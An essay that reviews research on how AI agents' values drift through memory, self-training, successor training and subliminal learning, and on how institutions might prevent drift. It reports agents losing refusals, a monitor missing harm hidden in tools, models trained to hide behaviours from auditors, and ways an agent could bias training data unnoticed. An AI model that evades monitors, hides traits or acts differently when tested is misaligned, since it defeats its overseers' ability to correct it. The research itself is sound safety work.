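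Atif and colleagues' characters received no rewards, but Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, showed agents a record of how much their earlier choices had earned. The agents solved mathematics problems either with a programming tool, which deducted 0.7 from their reward, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A right answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. A sensible agent would often skip the tool on easy problems and use it on many hard ones.

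The agents carried the habit of not using the tool over from easy problems to hard ones. One model that Han and colleagues had trained to use the tool at first used it on 57.3% of hard problems, but on only 17.2% after five rounds of experience with easy ones. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using a tool is hardly a value, but the same process could affect habits that matter more, such as asking for permission.

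Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that a coding agent became much less disposed to refuse harmful requests when it could read notes from its own earlier work. They had the agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them in its context. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the rate without notes.

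Agents can also rewrite their own standing instructions or build new tools. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let a simulated personal assistant do this while it handled someone's emails, calendar and finances. They then stopped the updates and compared the assistant with a copy that had never changed itself. The tasks contained no request to behave unsafely, but some updates were useful for one task and harmful in the next. In one case, an agent built a tool that hid private details only when asked to.

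In the final tests, the self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none. This overstates the usual difference, because Das and colleagues had searched for cases where only the self-updating agent failed. Their results for all the candidate tests they tried are more informative, though these came from the same search. The self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 candidates (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the self-updating agent failed on 514 candidates, and only the unchanged one failed on 242. If the updates had made no difference, we would expect about 378 of each. So the updates consistently pushed the agents towards unsafe behaviour, but the results also varied a lot, either by chance or because some updates happened to help.

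Das and colleagues also trained a monitor that read one model's written reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs. The monitor did worst when the agent had put the fault into a tool, because the agent could then do harm by using the tool even when its reasoning was harmless.

### When the parameters change too

There is much less evidence about agents that change their own parameters. The most direct evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who compared models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. They ran it for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses gradually declined. Every model they tested after training on data it had generated was less safe than before, although the data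 contained nothing explicitly harmful.

They also tested an agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising tasks matched to its ability. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The change was in its parameters, so deleting its notes would not have reversed it. A round of additional safety training raised one self-trained programming model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. The emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was much easier to correct, but the models and tests were too different to conclude that self-training does more lasting damage.

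These experiments mostly measure whether a model still refuses or avoids something. That behavior may decline because new training overwrites old training, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model has acquired a new aim. None of the experiments tracks an agent that updates its parameters through months of real work. A good test for random drift would also compare many identical copies after different experiences, which none of these experiments does.

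### Chance or prior leanings

Most of the drift in these experiments has a direction, set partly by the model's prior leanings and partly by its surroundings. Saebo and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the leanings, though the comments they used for and against each value may not have been equally persuasive. In Arike and colleagues' market, messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty that developers train into models. An investor who explained that higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than one who bluntly demanded them. But leanings can't explain all of the drift, since agents also drifted towards whatever had recently earned a reward.

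An agent that gives up an assigned goal because of its leanings may still have the same implicit values. GPT-5 mini had the same parameters at the ninth request as at the first. Its instructions lost influence to a preference for security that probably came from its training. A new employee whose boss tells her to skip safety checks might obey for a week and then start doing them again. Her boss would say she had drifted, even though her values were the same.

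Chance can still decide when an agent changes. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and it behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Another copy might have met such a customer on the first day or not for months. If each customer had a 1 in 60 chance of causing this change, about 36% of copies would still be unaffected after 60 customers, but fewer than 1% after 300. Copies that seem to be drifting apart may therefore be making the same change at different times.

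Feedback between agents can make a chance difference last. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, groups of eight agents chose each round whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them did. Groups colluded more after early successes and less after early failures. When four agents were enough, one model trained against collusion still colluded 35.7% of the time. If each agent independently colluded at that rate, about 31% of groups would succeed in the first round by chance. Those groups might then collude more and the others less, even though all the agents started with the same parameters and instructions. This would be random drift in what the groups do, though deleting the shared history would undo it.

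Whether drift changes the model's leanings matters for lock-in. Someone who tried to fix an agent's goal permanently by writing it into the instructions could fail if the model leaned strongly the other way. The leaning might last much longer than the written goal, since every restart would bring it back. If the agent also updates its parameters, its leanings can change too. We can't infer from experiments with a few hundred training steps where those leanings would be after years of learning.

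## Models trained on the output of earlier models

When an AI company replaces a model, the old model often helps make the new one. It may write training examples, rate the new model's answers or do part of the research. The old model's values can influence the new one's in each of these ways, and small errors in passing on values could add up over many models.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Anthropic used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At "leads", the second-highest level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

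Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based its figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outsiders can't easily check these figures. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR thought that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

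The 26% also measures who does the work, not whose values end up in the next model. A person could decide everything about how the next Claude should behave and leave all the programming to the current one. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems may soon be able to design and train their successors. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he writes that each Claude could then come from the one before it with no human involvement.

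### How chance can fix a value

In a closed line of models, each model learns only from the one before. For example, when the first model finds a mistake in work it has already handed over, and its instructions don't cover this, it might tell the user 30% of the time and otherwise correct the mistake silently. To train the second model, the developer collects 100 of the first model's responses to such situations. If the first model told the user in 34 of them, the second model learns to do so 34% of the time. The third model then learns from 100 of the second model's responses, and so on.

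Population geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance. If $p_t$ is the share of responses in which model $t$ tells the user, then

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{X}{100}, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(100,\, p_t)$$

$X$ is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$. The first generation typically changes the share by about 4.6 percentage points. The expected share stays at 30% in every generation because the errors average zero.

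Diversity, however, tends to fall. We can measure it as the chance that two responses from the same model differ, which is $D = 2p(1-p)$, or 0.42 at the start. The new model reproduces the mix of the 100 responses it learned from, so we can think of each new response as a copy of one of them. One time in 100, two new responses copy the same original and must agree. The rest of the time they differ as often as two responses from the old model would. So

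$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) D_t$$

Expected diversity therefore falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is at about 37% of its starting value.

Eventually the share reaches 0% or 100%, which are both absorbing states. If a model never tells users about its mistakes, its successor has no examples of doing so to learn from, and if a model always tells them, its successor has no examples of staying silent. Since the expected share is still 30%, the line ends at 100% with probability 0.3 and at 0% with probability 0.7. By a standard approximation, reaching either end takes about 120 generations on average.

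Random drift in a closed line of models can itself end in a fixed value that nobody chose. If 1,000 developers each started such a line from the same model, about 300 would end up with models that always tell the user and about 700 with models that never do. No one could predict which result a given developer would get. But these models would have no special reason to protect the result, unlike an agent that guards a stored goal, and a developer could undo it by adding examples of the lost behaviour to the training data.

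The process could also be very slow. With three new models a year, 120 generations would take 40 years. The time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so with 10,000 examples per generation it would take about 4,000 years. However, chance affects training in other ways besides the choice of examples. Copies of BERT that learned from the same examples still handled some sentences very differently, so the speed of drift depends on how much the result varies between repeated runs. If runs that should have produced a share of 30% were typically off by 10 percentage points, the line of models would drift as fast as if each model had learned from only 21 examples.

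### What keeps a value from becoming fixed

Fresh data can prevent this outcome. Suppose a tenth of the examples in each generation come from people, who admit such mistakes 30% of the time. The share then fluctuates around 30%, with a typical deviation of about 10 points. It may still reach zero now and then, but the human examples can bring the behaviour back. They act like weight decay, which limits how far a randomly moving parameter can go.

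Selection makes the change directed rather than random. If the developer has a rater choose the training examples, and the rater is 5% more likely to choose a response that admits a mistake than one that doesn't, the chance that admitting mistakes becomes universal rises from 30% to about 95%. The line of models still ends with a fixed value, but most of the 1,000 developers would get the same one.

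A developer can also correct the share deliberately, by measuring it in each generation and adding examples until it returns to the intended level. This works only for dispositions that the developer thinks to measure.

### Model collapse

Researchers have run experiments on such lines of models, though they mostly looked at the quality of the output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported the results of training models on text that earlier models had produced. *Context Collapse* (2026) says they found that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour became much narrower. They described this damage, which researchers call model collapse, as irreversible. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) recounts that Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that quality or diversity gradually declined in such loops if each generation got too little fresh real data.

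Sampling helps to explain why rare things disappear first. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, in which case it is lost after one generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculated how long forgetting takes in simple cases. The time until a line of models forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. If the models learn a bell curve from $n$ samples per generation, its spread shrinks to almost nothing after roughly $n$ generations, so forgetting is slow when there are many samples.

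Many early studies replaced the old data with new model output in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with letting real and synthetic data accumulate, and found that accumulation avoids collapse. The example above shows why. If the developer keeps all earlier responses and adds 100 new ones each time, each batch is a smaller part of the whole than the last, so its random error matters less. The share would typically end up within about 6 percentage points of 30%, however many generations followed.

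Later work mostly agrees that retaining real data helps. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies found that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) both cite theoretical results that stability requires a large enough share of real data. *Context Collapse* treats model collapse as real but cites work suggesting that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups.

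None of this measures values directly, but we would expect a closed line of models to lose unusual moral views early because they are rare in the training data. That loss would be predictable, while chance would matter more in deciding which of several common views survived.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

A model can also pass a trait to the next model very faithfully through data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a preference for owls and had it write lists of random numbers. They then trained a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone.

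A student model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*. A student whose teacher had no favourite named it 12% of the time. Cloud and colleagues found similar increases across ten animals and trees. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's output and trained students on the rest. These students still encouraged crime and violence. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model.

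Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a student starts close enough to its teacher and takes one small step towards imitating it, the student will also move towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, even if it imitates the teacher only on unrelated inputs.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher acquired its love of owls in one small training step of size $\varepsilon$. Let $g_{\text{owl}}$ list how strongly each parameter affects the love of owls, and let $g_{\text{num}}$ list how strongly each affects the probability of writing some number, say 87. The teacher's step changes that probability by $\varepsilon\, g_{\text{num}} \cdot g_{\text{owl}}$. The student then takes a step of size $\eta$ to bring its own probability closer to the teacher's, which changes its love of owls by

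$$\Delta_{\text{owl}} = \eta\,\varepsilon\,(g_{\text{num}} \cdot g_{\text{owl}})^2$$

One factor in the square is the effect of owl training on the teacher's numbers, and the other is the effect of number training on the student's preference for owls. The two factors are equal because both models started with the same parameters, so their product is never negative. If training the teacher to prefer owls makes it write 87 less often, the student learns to write 87 less often too, and its preference for owls still increases.

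Suppose a model has two parameters, with slopes of 3 and −1 for owls and 1 and 2 for the number. Multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding the results gives 1, so with both step sizes at 0.1, the student's preference for owls rises by 0.01. In a student with different parameters, the slopes for the number might be 1 and 4 instead. Its own sum would then be −1, and imitating the same teacher would lower its preference for owls by 0.01. Over many numbers, such effects would tend to cancel out.

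### How reliably traits pass on

The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a bigger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change if the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many training steps in a small network with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of these outputs, and the other three had no assigned meaning. The student started with the same parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs, seeing only images of random noise. Afterwards it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared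 with 10% for guessing.

Most steps pushed the student very slightly towards recognising digits, and about 22% didn't push it that way at all. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight push from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This shows that the push caused the effect. Across 100 repetitions, accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%, so the student reliably gained some of the skill, but how much varied a lot.

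In language models the effect seems to be fragile. Researchers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with none.

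*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) also found that the trait transferred only with low-rank training (LoRA). It traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, similar to a persona vector. Some preferences, such as one for giraffes, didn't transfer, and steering the model directly couldn't produce them either. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell whether the original owl result also depended on LoRA.

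The results also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), students based on Llama 3.1 named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Both teams used LoRA, so the difference may lie in the details of training. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as evidence that the trait travels mainly through accidental connections in the network, which would explain why teacher and student need to share them.

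Unlike random drift, subliminal learning carries a trait to the next model in a consistent direction, but it can preserve the results of random drift. If a teacher acquired an odd preference by chance, every student with the same starting model might inherit it, and a developer who read the training data would find nothing wrong.

Chance may affect a model's values even without a teacher model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. By leaving out selected numbers, they changed which animal the models called their favourite. The selection that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with a different seed or data order. They describe the work as preliminary, and chose the numbers deliberately. A developer who removed some data for unrelated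 reasons would probably cause a much smaller shift, but its direction could differ from run to run.

### Whether today's lines are closed

Today's lines of models differ from the closed line in almost every important way. Developers still have large stores of human text, set new training targets for each generation, and test new models and try to correct the faults they find. Successors often start from fresh parameters, in which case subliminal learning should have little effect, though it could still pass traits between versions built on the same starting model. A new model also learns from so many examples that sampling error alone should barely change a common disposition. Changes between generations are therefore more likely to be directed than random, because training targets and raters push in a consistent direction.

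These lines could become more closed even if human data never ran out. Suppose the old model selects the human texts used to train the new one, and it tends to rate texts that match its outlook slightly higher. The fresh data would then no longer pull the new model back towards human views. As the 5% example showed, a slight preference can determine the outcome if it works the same way in every generation.

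Such a preference might be hard to notice in a company where AI does much of the research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch gradual problems across many agents as well as immediate threats. But an agent could choose slightly unbalanced training examples without doing anything that looked dangerous in a single record.

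Even if a line of models lost a value in this way, the company could restore it from human texts in its archive, provided somebody noticed the loss and still wanted the value back. Later models might be poor judges of whether the value was missing or worth restoring, since they would have learned from data in which it had become rare.

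## An institution designed to cancel drift

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could keep its goal stable even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted. It would give as much power as possible to systems that have hardly changed, and little to systems that have acted and learned for a long time. A company that fears losing a value over many generations of models could take a similar measure by storing an early model and occasionally asking it what has changed.

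Suppose a country hands its elections to an institution of this kind, whose goal is to keep them free and fair. Thousands of AI systems maintain voter lists, count ballots and investigate complaints. The systems' values are implicit, and some of the systems have to keep learning because people keep inventing new ways to cheat.

### Resets and fresh copies

The simplest measure is to restore a system to an earlier state that the institution has tested. If a system has a 1% chance of drifting each year and nobody undoes the drift, the chance that it has drifted after a century is

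$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With a reset every year, the chance that the system is in a drifted state at any given moment stays at or below 1%.

However, the chance that the system drifts in at least one of the hundred years is still 63%. Resets only limit how long the drift lasts. A ballot counter that starts to favour one party slightly might cause one unfair election, but if a system that commands the police drifts, a year might be long enough for it to prevent the next reset.

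A reset removes both random and directed changes that happened after the restored state was saved. But it doesn't remove the cause of a directed change. If investigating complaints makes systems suspicious of voters, the restored copy will become suspicious too. A reset also brings back any fault in the saved state that the tests missed.

An institution that constantly reset everything would be incompetent. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest frequent resets only for tasks that need little background, which might include counting ballots but not a three-year fraud investigation. If a task needs a new skill, the institution could experiment to find the smallest change that would give a trusted system that skill, then test the changed system.

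The institution could have a fresh copy of the original system judge new or important questions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes an AGI that enforces a constitution and compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The reloaded copy would also check whether systems that had kept learning still held their original goals.

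A fresh copy of the stored system can expose even common-cause drift. If all the working systems have gradually come to accept long queues in poor districts, the fresh copy has not had the experiences that changed them. But a copy stored in 2030 and started in 2130 would have to learn a lot about the world before it could judge anything, and what it learned might change its values or give it a slanted picture. Finnveden and colleagues would start several copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could comment on how to brief further copies, and then discuss the question together. If their verdicts differed, the institution would know that the briefing had affected the outcome. It would not notice an error that all the briefings contained.

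### Voting among copies

For drift that is effectively random, Finnveden and colleagues propose that many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and the majority decides. Suppose eleven copies vote on whether to annul an election, and each has drifted with probability 10%. The chance that at least six have drifted is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{11-k} \approx 0.0003$$

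or about 0.03%. The chance of a wrong decision would be lower still, because copies that had drifted in different directions would not all vote the same way.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of common-cause drift, for instance from a misleading report that all the copies have read. The table shows how likely a drifted majority is with and without this common cause.

| Number of copies | Independent drift only | With a 1% common cause |
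|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 31 | less than 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Adding copies makes the independent part vanish but does nothing about the common cause.

Voting also depends on resets. If eleven copies each have a 1% chance of drifting per year and nobody resets them, the chance that a majority has drifted after a century is about 82%, compared with 63% for a single copy. With yearly resets, the chance that a majority drifts in any one year is about 4 in 10 billion, or about 0.04% over a million years. But a common cause of drift with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once in that time. The long-term safety of the institution would depend almost entirely on preventing shared failures.

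The harm a vote can do is at least limited. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, points out that a majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as its average member, even if the members' errors are correlated. A majority can be wrong only when at least half the members are wrong, so if members are wrong 10% of the time on average, the majority is wrong at most 20% of the time.

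In practice, copies will probably be neither fully independent nor identical in their errors. If the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ copies are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes: if the correlation persists, adding voters doesn't keep making the result more reliable.

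*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this correlation for 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model typically had a correlation of about 0.91, so a team of thirty copies was equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the team's answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74–79% if the copies had not shared a bias on each question.

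The teams then discussed their answers for three rounds, which reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. This is a problem for the plan to have fresh copies discuss a question, because an observer might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

Using different models doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than with teams of a single model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different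 companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

These experiments all involve factual mistakes that the models made from the start, whereas drift happens later. If copies started with the right goal and then drifted separately, voting could still work well. But most of the value change that researchers have measured in language models has been in a particular direction, and voting would not remove that.

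### Reviewers and a central interpreter

An AI investigator that has spent three years on a fraud case can't easily start again from a tested state. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that systems with less exposure should supervise it. If the investigator planned to remove 40,000 people from the voter list, a reviewer that hadn't read three years of fraudsters' messages could block the plan. The reviewer might be able to prevent a catastrophe, though it wouldn't know enough to judge every action.

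Review can catch both random and directed drift that comes from doing the work, even if all the investigators have drifted in the same way, but it can't catch faults that the reviewers share. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken. The election reviewers might similarly block an investigator that had simply learned something they didn't know.

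Reviewers also need a standard to compare against. Each could use its own understanding of fair elections and check that other systems don't stray too far from it. Or a central group of judges could decide what the goal requires, and reviewers would check whether each system could predict the judges' rulings reasonably well and intended to follow them. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer the central version if the goal is complex. The institution could put a lot of resources into getting one interpretation right, and reviewers could compare a system's predictions with actual rulings. A system that intended to follow the judges would also ask them when it was unsure, whereas one with its own slightly wrong version of the goal might act without asking.

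Central interpretation mainly prevents branches from drifting apart at random, as when northern and southern offices gradually develop different ideas of what a valid ballot is. But if the judges drift, every branch that follows them will make the same error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone else acts on a ruling. In an institution spread over several solar systems, a ruling could take years to arrive, so the branches would have to decide more for themselves.

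### Testing behaviour and looking inside

The institution could also test its systems in simulated situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can show which systems to reset, though they don't undo drift themselves. They can detect random, directed and common-cause drift, as long as the drift shows up in the situations tested.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it handles a million cases a year, a perfect record on those tests is compatible with about 1,000 failures a year. This assumes that the tests resemble real cases and that the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

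A test result can also become outdated as soon as the system learns something. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language models, reports a proof that a model can pass every behavioural test and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless training step. The proof shows only that such models are possible, not that ordinary training produces them. But an institution that wanted a guarantee could not rely on old tests after changing a system's parameters, which is another reason to reset often.

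Inspecting a system's internal computation might reveal problems that its behaviour doesn't. Finnveden and colleagues imagine tools that detect doubt about the institution's principles in a system's thoughts, or that amount to mind-reading. Current methods can do a little of this. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature by starting from misbehaviour they already knew about.

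*AuditBench* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could find hidden behaviours in language models without knowing what to look for. Researchers had trained the behaviours into 56 models and had also trained the models not to confess to them. The agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's answers. The most effective of these had other models write a wide range of prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that had done well on their own did not help the agent.

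Success also varied greatly with how a model had acquired its behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against detection made the audit harder. The researchers had planted the behaviours and knew what counted as finding them. An institution would face a harder task because nobody would have a description of a value that had drifted at random.

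So in early 2026 inspection was a useful addition to questioning a model but could not replace it. Interest is growing quickly. *From Interpretability to Control* counts 11 papers on explaining models at a 2026 workshop, up from two the year before. Much of the new work involves changing parts of a model to see what happens. But the proposals still have to assume inspection good enough to certify an AI system's values. Forethought says that two countries could in principle verify that each other's military and police AI systems obeyed a treaty, given *future* advances in understanding an AGI's parameters.

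### Drift or learning

Most of these measures suppress good changes as well as bad ones. A reset, for example, erases new insights about fairness along with new prejudices. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that many institutions would want to be influenced by reflection and learning about the world. Such an institution would have to distinguish drift from learning before it reset anything.

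Each of their three grounds for suspecting drift suggests a test. Suppose a judge in the election institution studies a decade of political disinformation and concludes that the country should postpone its next election until voters are better informed.

1. **A plain contradiction.** The institution compares the conclusion with what the original system clearly stated. If it said that elections must take place every four years without exception, the judge has clearly departed from this.
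2. **Rejection by a less-informed copy.** If the original statement doesn't settle the matter, a copy that hasn't studied the disinformation gets a faithful summary of the judge's reasoning and can question the judge about it. Other AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would make the copy object.
3. **Dependence on irrelevant details.** Several copies study the same material in different orders. If only those that read about disinformation first want to postpone the election, the reading order has decided the verdict.

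The second test is the hardest to apply fairly, because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible. For example, "The doctor put a healthy woman to sleep and removed her kidney" is accurate, but it leaves out that she was donating the kidney to her brother. Finnveden and colleagues say the institution would need either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar for the less-informed copy to conclude that the other copy must be wrong.

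Even given a faithful summary, the earlier version might reject an improvement. Someone from the year 1600 who heard an accurate account of why many countries now allow people to leave their religion might be confident that we had broken a rule nobody should ever break, though most of us would call the change progress. The test can show that the institution's values have moved further than the earlier version would accept, but not whether the move was a mistake. The third test would miss a bias that affected every copy regardless of the order in which they read.

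False alarms could also be common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems have drifted, and a review catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the 990 that have merely learned something. Only about 8% of the 108 flagged systems would have drifted. If the institution reset all of them, it would lose the useful experience of 99 systems to correct nine. An institution concerned above all with preventing drift might accept this, but it would learn slowly.

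### An argument that persuades every copy

Wei Dai's example of the pleasure device, in which a flawed argument convinces every AI system in a civilisation, is a problem for most of these measures. The reviewers and a fresh copy of the original would have the same flaw in their reasoning, so the vote would be unanimous. If the argument was persuasive wherever it came in the reading list, the order test wouldn't expose it either.

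A more specific goal might not help. Instead of maximising pleasure, the civilisation could decide to produce as many copies of one approved device as possible. But the device might be a poor one, and another bad argument could still mislead the systems about how to produce more copies.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution could stop thinking about any line of argument that regularly made reviewers conclude that a system was compromised, or that left copies in permanent disagreement. If the institution still had to make a decision, it could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best. Weak AI systems could learn to recognise such arguments and keep them away from the other systems.

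This would work for arguments that cause visible trouble, but not for an argument that persuades everybody, because it would cause no trouble. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch all such arguments. Finnveden replied that the institution could be unreasonably conservative, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy.

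Stopping philosophy would make any mistake in the original values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could stay stable if nobody was allowed to examine it. Stopping philosophy may also require stopping technology, since, as Dai pointed out, new technology often raises philosophical questions. If people learned to copy their minds into computers, the election institution would have to decide whether each copy could vote. Even without considering the question, it would end up with some answer, perhaps a very bad one.

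An institution could also halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues don't think that such progress alone is likely to cause drift, but stopping it would leave little to learn and spare the institution dilemmas it had not considered in advance. This is partly why they are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it was willing to give up economic growth and new technology. They are less sure about trillions of years, which would require space travel. A civilisation that halted technology too early might never be able to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes.

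Dai's broader complaint was that feasibility is the wrong question. If the only way to achieve lock-in loses 99% of the future's potential value, that is more important to know than that lock-in is possible. An institution that kept thinking and took precautions against bad reasoning might lose less, but it would have to accept that its values might change. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that careful moral thinking might lead all such institutions to similar conclusions, whatever their starting points. If so, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could lock in whatever values they liked.

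### What the institution would need first

To preserve its values, the institution first has to identify them. It can store the original system perfectly, but that system's implicit values came from a partly random training process. If the system acquired an odd preference by chance, perhaps about which voters are trustworthy, every fresh copy would have it too. Reviewers would treat the preference as the standard, and resets would restore it whenever a working system lost it. The institution would prevent later drift but make the results of earlier drift permanent.

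The original system also has to be well enough aligned. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than aligning AI in general. Human-level systems would be enough, and their values could differ somewhat from the founders'. If the institution could ban unaligned AI, its own systems would not have to compete with it, so the builders could use very slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's thinking in great detail. Finnveden and colleagues expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and investment. They are less optimistic that people will solve it in time, and think that failure would probably lead to misaligned AI systems ruling the world.

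Inspection would have to be trustworthy, because otherwise a system good at passing tests could become the "tested state" to which all the others return. The people or AI systems in charge of the archive would also need monitoring, because anyone who could secretly replace the stored original could change the whole institution at the next reset.

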